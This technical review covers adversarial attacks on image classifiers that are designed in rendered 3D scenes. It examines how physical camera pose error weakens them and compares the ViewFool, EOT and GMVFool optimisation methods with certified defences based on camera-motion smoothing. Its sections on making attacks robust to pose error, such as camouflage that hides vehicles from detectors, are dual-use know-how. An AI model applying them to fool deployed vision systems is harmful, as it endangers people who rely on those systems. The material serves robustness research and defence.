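# Robustness of adversarial attacks on 3D scenes to physical camera and viewpoint error

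## Attacks designed in a rendered scene, and how a real camera misses the intended pose

An adversarial attack on a vision system is an input chosen to make the system give a wrong answer, such as a traffic sign that a detector fails to find. Some attackers and testers design these inputs in a rendered scene, a digital 3D model from which software can compute the image a camera would take from any position. The designer can place the virtual camera exactly. In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) present a method for finding camera positions from which an image classifier errs. They point out that a person can bring a real camera only near such a position, so the photograph may not mislead the classifier as the render did. They also note that a digital copy always differs somewhat from the real object, so a photograph can fail even when the camera is in the right place.

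### Renders, poses and reconstructed scenes

Rendering computes an image from a description of a scene. Kato, Beker and colleagues, in *Differentiable Rendering* (2020), treat the renderer as a function of shape, material, lighting and camera. Changing only the camera input gives an image of the same scene from another viewpoint. A differentiable renderer also lets a program calculate how a small change in an input affects the image, and use this to search for a scene that a classifier gets wrong.

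The camera pose consists of six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. Dong and colleagues write them as yaw, pitch and roll followed by a shift along each of three axes, and bound the search so that a person can still recognise the object. Yaw may take any value, pitch stays within 30 degrees either way, and the shifts reach 0.5 units along two axes and 1 unit along the third, from a starting point 4 units from the origin. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026), a framework for testing printed patches in reconstructed scenes, describes position by azimuth, elevation and distance from the target. It also includes the camera's intrinsics, meaning its focal length and the placement of the image centre. An error in the intrinsics, which are separate from the pose, can look much like a pose error.

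The intended pose is the camera pose at which the attack succeeded in the render. Pose error is the difference between that pose and the physical camera's actual pose, and pose tolerance is how large this error can get before the attack stops working.

Earlier attacks through renderers mostly used synthetic models, which have no physical counterpart. Newer work reconstructs a real object from photographs, usually in one of two forms. One is the neural radiance field (NeRF), introduced in *NeRF* (Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020). It is a neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To colour a pixel, the renderer queries the network at points along the ray from the camera through that pixel, then adds up the colours, weighting each by the density at its point and by how much material lies in front. Training adjusts the network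 until its renders match the photographs.

3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS) represents a scene as coloured, semi-transparent blobs instead of using a neural network. *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas et al., 2023) uses one to five million blobs per scene, each with its own position, shape and opacity. The renderer projects the blobs onto the image plane, sorts them by depth and blends them, producing 30 or more high-definition frames a second. This speed helps when testing an attack from thousands of poses.

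Both methods require the camera's pose for every training photograph, and for real objects software has to estimate it. Mildenhall and colleagues used COLMAP, a structure-from-motion program that matches points across many photographs and uses the matches to estimate each camera's pose. Dong and colleagues did the same with 100 photographs of each object, taken with a handheld phone. The scene therefore contains some pose error before anyone designs an attack in it.

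### Three kinds of attack

*RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 28 works, sorts attacks by the part of the scene that changes. It counts 15 works on texture, seven on geometry, five on object pose, two on illumination and one on sensors. This scheme puts ViewFool under object pose and a search for deceptive camera rotations around a face under sensors, although both look for a viewing angle that fools the model. For studying camera error, it is more useful to sort attacks by who chooses the pose.

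An adversarial viewpoint attack relies only on the camera's pose, without painting or reshaping the object. For example, ViewFool found a pose from which ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, labels an ordinary traffic light a canoe. If the camera misses the intended pose and ends up where the classifier works properly, the attack has no effect.

How likely an attack is to survive camera error depends on the size of the failing region around the intended pose. Hull and colleagues report a 2019 result by Alcorn and others, who found that the classifier Inception-v3 got 97% of the pose space wrong for objects that it recognised in their usual poses. In such a space, a camera that misses one bad pose will probably hit another, though the figure comes from synthetic objects and includes orientations that few real objects take. By contrast, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks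 Beyond the Image Space*, looked for changes too small for a person to notice. They turned and shifted objects in the graphics program Blender, which is geometrically equivalent to moving the camera, and penalised changes to the image. An attack that small tolerates very little pose error, since a real camera one degree off would usually change the pixels more than the attack does. For the differentiable version of their pipeline, they assumed that the camera's position, rotation and field of view were known and constant.

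With an adversarial texture or object, the attacker fixes the surface in advance and other people choose the pose. The best-known example is the 3D-printed turtle in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* by Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017). Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that a classifier classified it as a rifle from most of the angles shown. In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) design camouflage that hides vehicles from detectors while the camera's pitch, azimuth and distance vary. The attacker prepares this kind of attack for a range of poses, so pose error means that real cameras fall outside that range or cluster in the part of it where the attack is weak.

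For many printed patches, the attacker picks a single view of the target, the anchor view, and optimises the pattern so that the model fails on that image. Yuan and Zhang study patches made this way, which stay fixed once they are on the object even when the camera's view changes. To prepare the patch for other views, attackers commonly distort the anchor image at random during optimisation. Unlike an adversarial viewpoint, a patch still fills part of the image when the camera misses the intended pose, though it appears narrower, smaller or partly out of sight, so its effect can fade gradually.

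### Where pose error comes from

The most obvious source of pose error is camera placement. A tester reads the intended pose off a screen and tries to reproduce it with a handheld phone, but can't match the position or orientation exactly. Dong and colleagues filmed around the intended pose instead of trying to match it in a single photograph.

Before placing the camera, the tester has to know where the intended pose lies in the room. Structure from motion recovers cameras and points in a coordinate frame whose origin, axes and scale are arbitrary. Converting a pose from that frame to a position on a tabletop takes seven numbers (three for rotation, three for translation and one for scale), and an error in any of them displaces every intended pose. If the scale is wrong by 2%, a camera meant to be 1 m from the object will be 2 cm too near or too far. If the frame is misaligned by 1 degree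 around the object, the same camera will be 1.7 cm to one side.

A tester can avoid both problems by taking the photograph first, then estimating the camera's pose and rendering the scene from there. Yuan and Zhang do this for photographs of printed patches. The camera no longer has to hit a chosen pose, but the method now depends on how accurately the pose is estimated, which they list among its limits.

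Changes in focal length or cropping alter the image even when the camera stays still. Dong and colleagues captured frames of 1600 by 900 pixels, but ResNet-50 normally takes an input of 224 by 224, so the frames are resized and cropped before classification. When 900 pixels are reduced to 224, a 14-pixel error in the crop's position shifts the classifier's input by about 3.5 pixels. On phones, autofocus and stabilisation can also change the effective focal length or the crop from one frame to the next.

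The last source of pose error is motion. A camera on a car or in a walking person's hand keeps moving, so the pose in the image depends on when the exposure happens. Motion also blurs the image. A camera panning at 30 degrees per second turns one degree during an exposure of 1/30 of a second.

Smearing is partly an appearance error, meaning a difference between render and photograph that would remain even if the real camera stood exactly at the intended pose. Reconstruction causes some of this error by blurring detail or leaving stray blobs in regions that few photographs cover. Lou and colleagues describe a subtler fault in standard 3DGS, which stores surface colour and lighting together, so the render keeps the lighting from the original photographs. Printing adds further error because printers cannot reproduce every colour that an optimiser may choose, but this does not affect adversarial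 viewpoints, which involve no printing. Yuan and Zhang do not evaluate lighting changes, shadows, weather, motion blur, print artefacts or surface reflectance.

Lou and colleagues make a similar distinction. They separate the gap between rendered and captured images from the gap between the conditions a simulator samples and those that occur in reality. They count lighting as one of these conditions, along with pitch, azimuth and distance, so they group lighting errors with viewpoint errors. When studying camera error, it is better to separate the two, because a steadier tripod corrects only viewpoint errors.

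When a photograph fails to fool the model, the tester can't tell from that failure alone which error caused it. If the tester can estimate the camera's actual pose, rendering the scene from that pose can help identify the cause. If the render also fails to fool the model, the pose error is enough to explain the result. If the render succeeds, that suggests either a difference in appearance between the render and the photograph or a mistake in the estimated pose.

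### What a small error does to the image

The pinhole camera, the simplest model of how a lens forms an image, gives a sense of the sizes involved. A point that lies X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres in front of the camera lands

x = f · X / Z

pixels from the image centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. For an image w pixels wide with a field of view of α degrees, f = (w/2) / tan(α/2). An image of 224 pixels with a field of view of 60 degrees therefore has a focal length of 112 / tan 30°, or about 194 pixels. The other figures follow from these two formulas and ordinary trigonometry.

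| Change | Effect in the 224-pixel image |
|---|---|
| Camera turns 1° left, right, up or down | Image centre shifts by about 3.4 pixels |
| Camera rolls 1° about its own axis | Centre stays put; the middle of each edge moves about 2 pixels |
| Camera moves 1 cm sideways, object 1 m away | Object shifts by about 1.9 pixels |
| Same move, two points 1 m and 1.1 m away | Points shift by about 0.2 pixels relative to each other |
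| Camera moves 1 cm nearer, object 1 m away | Object grows by about 1% |
| Field of view is 58° instead of 60° | Everything grows by about 4% |
| Camera views a flat patch at 45° instead of head-on | Patch shrinks to 71% of its width |

On these figures, a small error in the camera's pose mostly shifts the whole image. Turning the camera by one degree moves the object further across the image than moving the camera sideways by a centimetre, and a crop centred on the object would undo nearly all of either shift. The shift may still matter, since Dong and colleagues cite experiments by Engstrom and others in which shifting and rotating a flat image was enough to mislead a classifier. However, only a change in the camera's position changes which surfaces face it. Moving it a centimetre sideways at a distance of one metre changes the viewing angle by roughly 0.6 degrees and shifts near and far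 points relative to each other by a fifth of a pixel.

An angular error away from head-on narrows a flat patch more when the anchor view is already oblique. If the patch is small compared with its distance from the camera, its apparent width is proportional to the cosine of the viewing angle, measured from head-on. Starting from a head-on view, an error of 10 degrees reduces the apparent width by about 1.5%. Starting from 45 degrees, a further 10 degrees away from head-on reduces the remaining width by almost a fifth. A tolerance in degrees is therefore hard to interpret without the anchor view from which it was measured.

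Geometry gives the change in the image but not the model's response to it, which has to come from experiments. These mostly report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested images on which the attack has its intended effect. Yuan and Zhang write it, for a set B of images taken under similar conditions, as

ASR(B) = (1/|B|) · Σ s(x),

where s(x) is 1 if the attack succeeds on image x and 0 if it does not. A set might hold all the views within one band of distance and angle, so that the rate can fall from band to band as the camera moves away from the anchor.

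The meaning of s varies from study to study. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the label the attacker chose, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Against a detector, success usually means that the object goes unreported. Dong and colleagues count every misclassification as a success, including mistakes the classifier makes without any search for a bad pose. ResNet-50 was right on 80.72% of ordinary views of their 100 synthetic objects, so an attacker who did nothing would score about 19% on this measure. The meaning of s also depends on which images are tested. A hundred frames from a video of one object can yield the same percentage as one photograph of each of a hundred objects, but the frames show a single object in neighbouring poses and provide little evidence about other objects.

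## Optimising an attack over a range of poses instead of one

An attacker who cannot place the camera exactly can allow for the error while designing the attack. The attacker can search for a pattern that works across a chosen range of poses if the attack is a painted object or a patch, or for a range of poses that mislead the classifier if it is an adversarial viewpoint.

### Fixed poses and a changing surface

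The usual method for painted objects is expectation over transformation (EOT), from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. An ordinary attack starts from an image x and looks for a similar image x′ that maximises log P(target | x′), the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen label. EOT maximises an average instead:

max over x′ of E[ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

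E is the average over transformations t drawn at random from a distribution T. For a 3D object, x is the original texture, x′ is the altered one, and each t renders a texture from one random pose. The distance d measures how different the altered render looks from the original render, and λ sets how much that difference counts against the attack. The designer picks T in advance, and the optimiser changes only the texture.

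At each step, the program renders the texture from a batch of 40 poses and averages the gradients. For a given pose, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the gradient is quick to compute. Setting up a new pose takes longer, so Athalye and colleagues reuse up to 80% of each batch in the next step.

Optimising an attack over a range of poses T gives no guarantee for poses outside T. Widening T generally requires a more visible change. For example, a change to an image that only has to work under rotations of up to 30 degrees can be smaller than one that must also work under shifts and rescaling. If T is too wide, there may be no texture within the permitted change that works.

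They measured success as the share of sampled poses from which the classifier outputs the target label. Across 10 digital objects with 20 target labels each, this share averaged 83.4% when the object could take any rotation. It averaged 96.4% for flat images, which they rotated by at most 22.5 degrees and also shifted, rescaled, brightened and darkened. They designed their 3D-printed turtle the same way, adding lighting, camera noise and printing errors to T.

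### An unchanged object and changing poses

ViewFool keeps the object fixed and optimises a distribution p of camera poses v. Dong and colleagues write the objective as

max over p of E[ L(f(R(v)), y) ] + λ · H(p)

R(v) is the render from pose v, f is the classifier and y is the correct label. The loss L is high when the classifier gives y a low probability. H(p) = −E[log p(v)] is the entropy of the pose distribution p, and it is larger when the poses are more spread out.

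Without the entropy term, the best distribution would put all its weight on the one pose with the highest loss, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. With the entropy term, and no restriction on the shape of p, the best distribution has a density proportional to exp(L/λ). It concentrates on the poses with the highest loss when λ is small and is almost uniform over the permitted range when λ is large.

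Dong and colleagues restrict p to a Gaussian squeezed into that range. For each of the six pose parameters, they draw u from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then compute

v = a · tanh(u) + b

Tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. Since a is half the width of the permitted range and b is its midpoint, v always stays within the range. For example, roll may vary from 20 to 160 degrees, so a is 70 and b is 90. A u of 0 gives 90 degrees, and a u of 1 gives about 143 degrees. The optimiser has to find a mean and a standard deviation for each parameter, which makes 12 numbers in total.

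Since NeRF rendering is differentiable, a program could in principle calculate how the loss changes with each of these numbers. However, rendering a 400 by 400 image with 128 points along each ray takes about 20 million evaluations of the network, and differentiation has to keep their intermediate results in memory. Dong and colleagues put the requirement at more than 300 GB of GPU memory. They estimate the gradient from random samples instead, using the identity

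gradient of E[L] = E[ L · gradient of log N(u; μ, σ²) ]

where N is the density of the normal distribution and the gradient is with respect to μ and σ. The right-hand side needs the value of the loss at each sampled pose but not its derivative. The renderer can therefore process an image in pieces, and the attacker only needs to see the classifier's outputs. One update works as follows, with the formulas written for a single pose parameter:

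1. Draw 50 values of ε from a standard normal distribution and set u = μ + σε.
2. Convert each u to a pose, render the object from there and record the loss L.
3. Move μ in the direction of the average of L · σε − 2λ · tanh(u).
4. Move σ in the direction of the average of L · σ(ε² − 1)/2 + λ · (1 − 2σε · tanh(u))/σ.

Step 3 moves the centre of the distribution towards samples with a high loss. Step 4 widens the distribution when high-loss samples are more than one standard deviation from the centre, and narrows it when they are close to the centre. The entropy term contributes λ/σ, which grows without limit as σ shrinks and so prevents the collapse. It also moves μ towards the middle of the permitted range, where tanh compresses the distribution least.

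A hundred updates require 5,000 renders per object. These took about 4.5 hours on one GPU, after 6.5 hours to fit the NeRF. The intended pose is the final centre, a · tanh(μ) + b.

The objective weights entropy by λ, but the effective weight also depends on σ. To stabilise the search, Dong and colleagues multiply the loss gradient by a factor that depends on σ but leave the entropy gradient unchanged. For the centre of the distribution this factor is σ², so the effective weight of entropy relative to loss is λ/σ². With their setting of λ = 0.01 and a σ of 0.1, that weight is 1, a hundred times λ.

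### How much width a camera needs

Dong and colleagues argue that a wider range of adversarial viewpoints is more resistant to camera error. Suppose only one pose parameter matters, and the camera's error in it is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 degrees. An attack that works only within 1 degree of the intended pose would succeed about 20% of the time, while one that works within 8 degrees would succeed about 95% of the time.

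A real camera must match the intended pose in six parameters. The last column below assumes that the six errors are independent and that the attack tolerates the same number of standard deviations of error in each.

| Tolerance | In standard deviations | Success, one parameter | Success, six parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1° | 0.25 | 20% | 0.006% |
| ±2° | 0.5 | 38% | 0.3% |
| ±4° | 1 | 68% | 10% |
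| ±8° | 2 | 95% | 76% |
| ±12° | 3 | 99.7% | 98% |

A tolerance that looks ample for one parameter can therefore still let a quarter of attempts fail. To bring joint success back to 95%, the attack would need to tolerate errors of about 2.6 standard deviations in every parameter, or 10.5 degrees in this example.

The calculation also assumes that the errors centre on zero, but a misaligned coordinate frame adds a constant offset. With an offset of 4 degrees, the one-parameter attack that tolerates 8 degrees succeeds 84% of the time instead of 95%. The calculation also treats the errors as independent, but a person who steps left usually turns the camera right to keep the object in frame, so the two errors partly cancel in the image.

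The argument for a wide distribution depends on the attack working throughout the region the distribution covers. ViewFool's objective doesn't ensure this, because it rewards a high average loss and a large spread, and a distribution can have both while including poses that the classifier gets right. The fitted σ therefore doesn't measure pose tolerance, which a tester has to find by moving the camera away from the intended pose and checking whether the attack still works. When Dong and colleagues did this in renders, the version with entropy remained more effective than the version without it.

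### Whether width also covers reconstruction error

Dong and colleagues also argue that using a wide range of viewpoints protects against flaws in the NeRF. They consider such flaws unlikely to mislead the classifier from many viewpoints unless someone has optimised them to do so. An attack that succeeds over a wide range should therefore succeed because of the object.

This is more convincing for wide ranges than for narrow ones. A blurred label or a stray blob is part of the reconstructed scene, so it also appears in renders from neighbouring poses and could affect every pose in a distribution a few degrees wide. The search also selects for high loss in the renders, so it may settle on regions where flaws in the reconstruction help the attack.

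Dong and colleagues' experiments on 100 synthetic objects allow a partial test. Each object was originally a Blender model, so they could produce an exact image of it from the intended pose and compare this with the NeRF render. They call the Blender images "real", although no physical camera was involved. Because there is no pose error, lens or printing, any loss of success comes from the reconstruction. The table gives the attack success rate on the NeRF render and then on the image of the original model.

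| Classifier and permitted motion | Without entropy | With entropy (λ = 0.01) | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, translation | 60% → 44% | 67% → 46% | Grows from 16 to 21 points |
| ResNet-50, rotation | 94% → 84% | 96% → 92% | Shrinks from 10 to 4 |
| ResNet-50, both | 96% → 87% | 98% → 91% | Shrinks from 9 to 7 |
| ViT-B/16, translation | 55% → 31% | 59% → 32% | Grows from 24 to 27 |
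| ViT-B/16, rotation | 87% → 78% | 91% → 85% | Shrinks from 9 to 6 |
| ViT-B/16, both | 91% → 77% | 92% → 88% | Shrinks from 14 to 4 |

Success on the original model rose in all six settings, so the entropy term appears to help. The gap between render and original shrank only in the four settings that allowed rotation. Each percentage point represents one object, and Dong and colleagues ran each search once, so the gains of one or two points in the translation settings could easily be chance. The 11-point gain for ViT-B/16, a transformer-based classifier, is less likely to be chance.

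These figures come from the centre of each distribution. They suggest that the entropy term leads the search to better centres, but they don't test whether success across a range of poses indicates a trustworthy reconstruction.

### Width in the wrong places

Entropy rewards a wider range of poses regardless of the camera's actual pose error. Doubling a Gaussian's standard deviation adds log 2, or about 0.69, to its entropy, whether from 1 degree to 2 or from 10 degrees to 20. The reward is also the same for every pose parameter. A camera on a good tripod may have almost no roll error but an uncertain distance from the object, and the objective would still reward a wider range of roll.

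A tester who has measured the camera's error could use it directly, by fixing the error distribution q and searching only for the best centre v₀:

max over v₀ of E[ L(f(R(v₀ + e)), y) ], with e drawn from q

Optimising an attack over a range of poses applies the principle of Expectation over Transformation (EOT) to camera viewpoints. The width of the range is now based on the equipment's pose error, and there is no parameter λ to choose. However, the resulting attack may not work with a less steady camera.

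A single Gaussian over poses has only one peak. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) plotted ResNet-50's loss against yaw and pitch in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* and found several separate regions of failure. If a classifier fails around 30 and 150 degrees but works in between, a Gaussian must either miss one region or stretch across poses where the attack fails. Dong and colleagues had recognised this limit and suggested repeating the search from different starting points or using a mixture.

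Ruan and colleagues used the mixture in a method called GMVFool. It replaces the Gaussian for u with a weighted sum of K Gaussians, each with its own mean and standard deviation, and optimises the weights too. K is an upper limit on the number of regions, since surplus components can overlap or shrink towards zero weight when an object has fewer than K. They also switched to a faster form of NeRF, which cut the search for one object from 8 hours to 3 minutes.

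Against ResNet-50, ViewFool's distributions had a success rate of 91.50% and an entropy of −10.14 (entropy can be negative for continuous quantities). GMVFool with five components had almost the same success rate, 91.56%, but a higher entropy of −0.69, meaning its distributions were more varied. Against Swin-B, a transformer, GMVFool's distributions were also more varied, but its success rate was 70.16%, compared with 73.85% for ViewFool.

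Whether the extra entropy helps with camera error depends on whether it comes from wider failure regions or from more of them. Someone filming around one intended pose gains nothing from a second region on the other side of the object. Splitting one Gaussian into five copies of the same width can add at most log 5, or about 1.6, to the entropy. The reported increase is about 9.4, so if the entropy figures are accurate, most of it must come from wider components. A direct test would still need to measure the attack's success as the camera moves away from the centre of each component.

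Ruan and colleagues designed GMVFool mainly for training more robust classifiers. Their training method, Viewpoint-Invariant Adversarial Training (VIAT), alternates between finding distributions of poses that raise the classifier's loss and adjusting the classifier to lower its loss on renders from those poses:

min over W of Σᵢ max over pᵢ of { E[ L(f_W(R(vᵢ)), yᵢ) ] + λ · H(pᵢ) }

W stands for the classifier's weights, and the sum runs over the training objects. To save time, VIAT updates the distributions for only some of the objects in each round. It also lets objects in the same category share distributions, because objects of the same kind, such as sofas, tend to cause errors from similar angles.

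On GMVFool's viewpoints, VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 8.98% to 59.61%, while training on random viewpoints raised it to only 33.52%. Replacing GMVFool's Gaussian mixture with ViewFool's single Gaussian in VIAT still gave 58.75%, so most of the gain came from adversarial training itself rather than the mixture. The benefit was much smaller on Objectron, a dataset of real-object videos, where accuracy rose by 0.5 to 5.5 percentage points across five categories. The viewpoints in those videos were not chosen to fool the classifier, so there was less room for improvement.

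### Average success and worst-case success

EOT and ViewFool both optimise averages. An attacker who needs to succeed at every pose in a range would instead optimise the result at the worst pose in that range. In the table below, A is the quantity the attacker wants to raise, which is the log-probability of the target label for a painted surface and the classification loss for a viewpoint. S is the set of poses or camera errors under which the attack must work.

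| What the attacker chooses | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Surface x′ | max over x′ of the average of A(t(x′)), with t drawn from T | max over x′ of the minimum of A(t(x′)) over all t in S |
| Viewpoint v₀ | max over v₀ of the average of A(R(v₀ + e)), with e drawn from q | max over v₀ of the minimum of A(R(v₀ + e)) over all e in S |

To optimise an attack's average performance over a range of poses, one must specify how likely each pose is, and the result depends on which poses are common. Optimising for the worst pose requires only the limits of the range, but a single difficult pose within them can determine the result.

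An average success rate can hide objects on which the attack works poorly. In Athalye and colleagues' 3D experiment, the average was 83.4% across 200 pairs of object and target label, but the standard deviation was 21.7 points, with a long tail of poor results. An average for a single object can also hide a range of angles where the attack fails. If an attack fails throughout a 60-degree arc of yaw and works everywhere else, it succeeds from 83% of yaw angles but fails every time for a camera in the middle of that arc.

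The choice of A also matters. EOT's average falls sharply if even a few poses give the target label a tiny probability, because the logarithm of a number near zero is very negative, so the optimiser gains a lot by improving those poses. ViewFool's loss has no upper limit, so very high values at some poses can make up for failure at others. For example, a loss of 10 at half the poses and 0.1 at the rest averages about 5, although the classifier is still right half the time. A loss of 3 at every pose has a lower average but gives the correct label a probability of only 5%, which is normally too low for the classifier to choose it.

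Defenders also use worst-case measures, but for them the worst pose is one where the classifier fails. In *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) counted a classifier as robust on a test image only if it was right at all 100 camera positions they sampled around the original position. One version of ResNet-50 classified 88.3% of images correctly from the original positions. When the camera could move up to 5 cm sideways, it classified only 63.3% correctly at all 100 positions.

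For a quarter of the images, the classifier was wrong from at least one camera position within 5 cm. This doesn't make them good targets for an attacker whose camera position is imprecise. If the classifier fails at one position in 100, the image counts as a failure under the defender's measure, but a camera placed at random in the range would land on that position only about once in 100 attempts.

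### Guarantees that a prediction will not change

The opposite of an attack that tolerates a wide range of poses is a proof that no pose within some range changes the classifier's answer. Hu and colleagues obtain such a guarantee by smoothing an existing classifier. The smoothed classifier averages the original's predicted probabilities over random camera movements around a given pose and chooses the class with the highest average.

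When two camera poses are close together, their clouds of random poses overlap heavily, so the averages cannot differ much. Suppose that the random motion along one axis is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, that the leading class has an average probability of at least p_A, and that every other class has at most p_B. The smoothed prediction then stays the same for any movement along that axis smaller than

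(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 10 cm, p_A = 0.84 and p_B = 0.16, the guaranteed radius is about 10 cm. If p_A rises to 0.99 and p_B falls to 0.01, it is about 23 cm.

Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for movements that combine translation in three directions with rotation about one fixed axis. The allowance is shared among these four components, so a certificate of one standard deviation allows a movement of one standard deviation in a single component, or half a standard deviation in all four at once.

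The formula guarantees that the prediction stays constant, whether or not it is correct. Hu and colleagues count only correct predictions, but the same calculation at an adversarial viewpoint would give a certified pose tolerance for the attack if the attack targeted the smoothed classifier.

They tested the method in MetaRoom, a simulated room in which they placed 20 household objects one at a time. The table shows the share of 120 test images that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly with a certificate covering the whole range. They trained these classifiers on images with similar camera motion and certified one axis at a time.

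| Camera motion | Certified range | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards and backwards | ±10 cm | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Sideways | ±5 cm | 83.3% | 70.8% |
| Up and down | ±5 cm | 81.7% | 89.2% |
| Roll | ±7° | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Pitch | ±2.5° | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Yaw | ±2.5° | 91.7% | 96.7% |

These ranges are comparable to the errors of a careful person with a handheld camera, but the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, not the original one. It holds with 99% confidence, based on 1,000 random poses per image. It also requires a dense, coloured 3D point cloud of the entire room, and assumes that images computed from that cloud match what the camera would see. If someone sticks a patch on the object, the cloud no longer matches the scene, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

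Hu and colleagues also tried smoothing on a robot arm with a camera in its hand, averaging predictions from 10 nearby camera poses, but did not calculate certificates for this test. For movements of up to 1.25 cm or 2.5 degrees, smoothing raised worst-case accuracy by 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the axis.

Ruan and colleagues adapted the approach to single objects and used it to check VIAT. Their certificate, ViewRS, replaces the point cloud with a NeRF of the object and adds Gaussian noise to all six pose parameters at once. With 1,000 samples per object around an ordinary viewpoint, ResNet-50's average certified radius rose from 0.105 to 0.150 after VIAT, and its certified accuracy rose from 41% to 77%.

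The radius is measured in units of half each parameter's permitted range. Ruan and colleagues equate a radius of 0.1 with changes of 3 degrees in pitch, 18 in yaw and 7 in roll, and 18 degrees is a tenth of yaw's half-range. Each figure applies only when the other parameters stay fixed, because the radius limits the combined change. If all six parameters move by the same fraction of their ranges, a radius of 0.1 allows only about 1 degree of pitch, 7 degrees of yaw and 3 degrees of roll. With 1,000 samples, the standard statistical bound caps the radius at about 0.25, even if the classifier is right on every sample. The certificate does not cover reconstruction error, because the samples are NeRF renders.

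Later work has tried to reduce the computation certificates require or make their guarantees stricter. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2024) reduces the number of images to compute by adding the random variation to pixels instead of camera poses. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* replaces the statistical guarantee with a deterministic one, on the grounds that a certificate that is occasionally wrong is not enough for safety-critical uses. Its method calculates limits on the value of every pixel as the camera moves, then checks whether any image within those limits could change the classifier's prediction.

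Deterministic proofs have so far covered much smaller camera movements. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a MetaRoom task with small networks and images of 32 by 56 pixels. Its example ranges are 0.00001 m of translation and 0.00025 degrees of rotation, which no handheld camera and few tripods could stay within. These ranges are around 10,000 times smaller than those Hu and colleagues certified by smoothing.

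Larger ranges are possible when the scene is flat. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) uses the homography between two views of a plane, an exact formula that maps each point in one image to a point in the other. The method needs no point cloud, but it requires a known lens and an unobstructed view. On handwritten digits, it verified 76% of cases for yaw changes of up to 1 degree, 25% for up to 5 degrees and none for up to 10 degrees. For a classifier that judges whether a runway is visible, it certified 16% of test images against 10 cm movements and 1% against 1-degree rotations.

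An image can fail certification even when no attack exists. The pixel limits include some images that no camera position could produce, and the classifier's answer may change only on those. The verifier can also run out of time, as it did in 178 cases in Durand and colleagues' test of traffic-sign classifiers. A low certified rate therefore does not show how many of the uncertified images have a failing pose nearby, or how precisely a camera would have to be placed to match it.

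## Simulated camera error: what pose sweeps in rendered scenes show

In a pose sweep, the tester moves a virtual camera away from the intended pose in known steps and records whether the attack still works in each render. Only the camera changes, so printing and lighting can't affect the comparison. However, the result depends on which camera errors the tester simulates and how closely the renders match what a real camera would capture.

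### ViewFool's fluctuation test

To imitate an imprecise photographer, Dong and colleagues drew 20 random viewpoints from a box around the centre of each pose distribution that ViewFool had found against ResNet-50. The box extended r% of each parameter's permitted range in both directions, with r ranging from 1 to 10, and all six parameters varied at once.

Camera error is hard to picture as a percentage of the permitted range, so the table below converts it. The distances assume that 4 scene units, the camera's starting distance from the origin, equal 1 m in the room.

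| Parameter | Width of permitted range | Error at r = 1% | Error at r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw | 360° | ±3.6° | ±36° |
| Pitch | 60° | ±0.6° | ±6° |
| Roll | 140° | ±1.4° | ±14° |
| Shift along x or z | 1 unit | ±0.25 cm | ±2.5 cm |
| Shift along y | 2 units | ±0.5 cm | ±5 cm |

The object stays in view at any yaw, so yaw must move the camera around the object rather than turn it on the spot. At a distance of 1 m, 3.6 degrees of yaw is about 6 cm along the arc, and 36 degrees is about 63 cm. The box is six times wider in yaw than in pitch only because the permitted range is six times wider. A photographer who can set every angle to within 1 degree would be well inside the smallest box for yaw but could fall outside it for pitch.

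Dong and colleagues compared the attack with the entropy term (λ = 0.01) and without it (λ = 0), and found that the version with entropy was more robust to these errors. They plot the success rates but don't give the values. A separate experiment, in which they varied λ, helps explain the difference. They reported the success rate at 100 viewpoints drawn from each distribution, the success rate at the distribution's centre, and the standard deviation of each angle.

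| λ | Success over the distribution | Success at the centre | Yaw spread | Pitch spread | Roll spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 96% | 4.6° | 1.7° | 2.5° |
| 0.0001 | 90.7% | 97% | 6.8° | 2.1° | 3.4° |
| 0.001 | 90.6% | 98% | 15.7° | 3.4° | 6.6° |
| 0.01 | 88.8% | 98% | 21.6° | 3.4° | 7.5° |
| 0.1 | 88.9% | 98% | 22.2° | 3.6° | 8.0° |
| 1 | 77.0% | 92% | 23.9° | 4.2° | 9.2° |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.01 makes the yaw spread nearly five times larger and lowers success over the distribution by about three percentage points. Success at the centre rises by two points, or two objects out of 100. Raising λ to 1 widens the yaw spread by only about 2 degrees more but lowers success over the distribution by another 12 points. Some of this loss may come from worse centres, because entropy also pulls the centre towards the middle of the permitted range, and success at the centre falls to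 92%.

Even with λ = 0, the distribution has some width. In theory it should shrink to a single pose, but the search ends after 100 updates, probably before that happens. The fluctuation test therefore compares a narrow distribution with a wide one. It doesn't include an attack optimised for one exact pose, which might be less robust to camera error than either.

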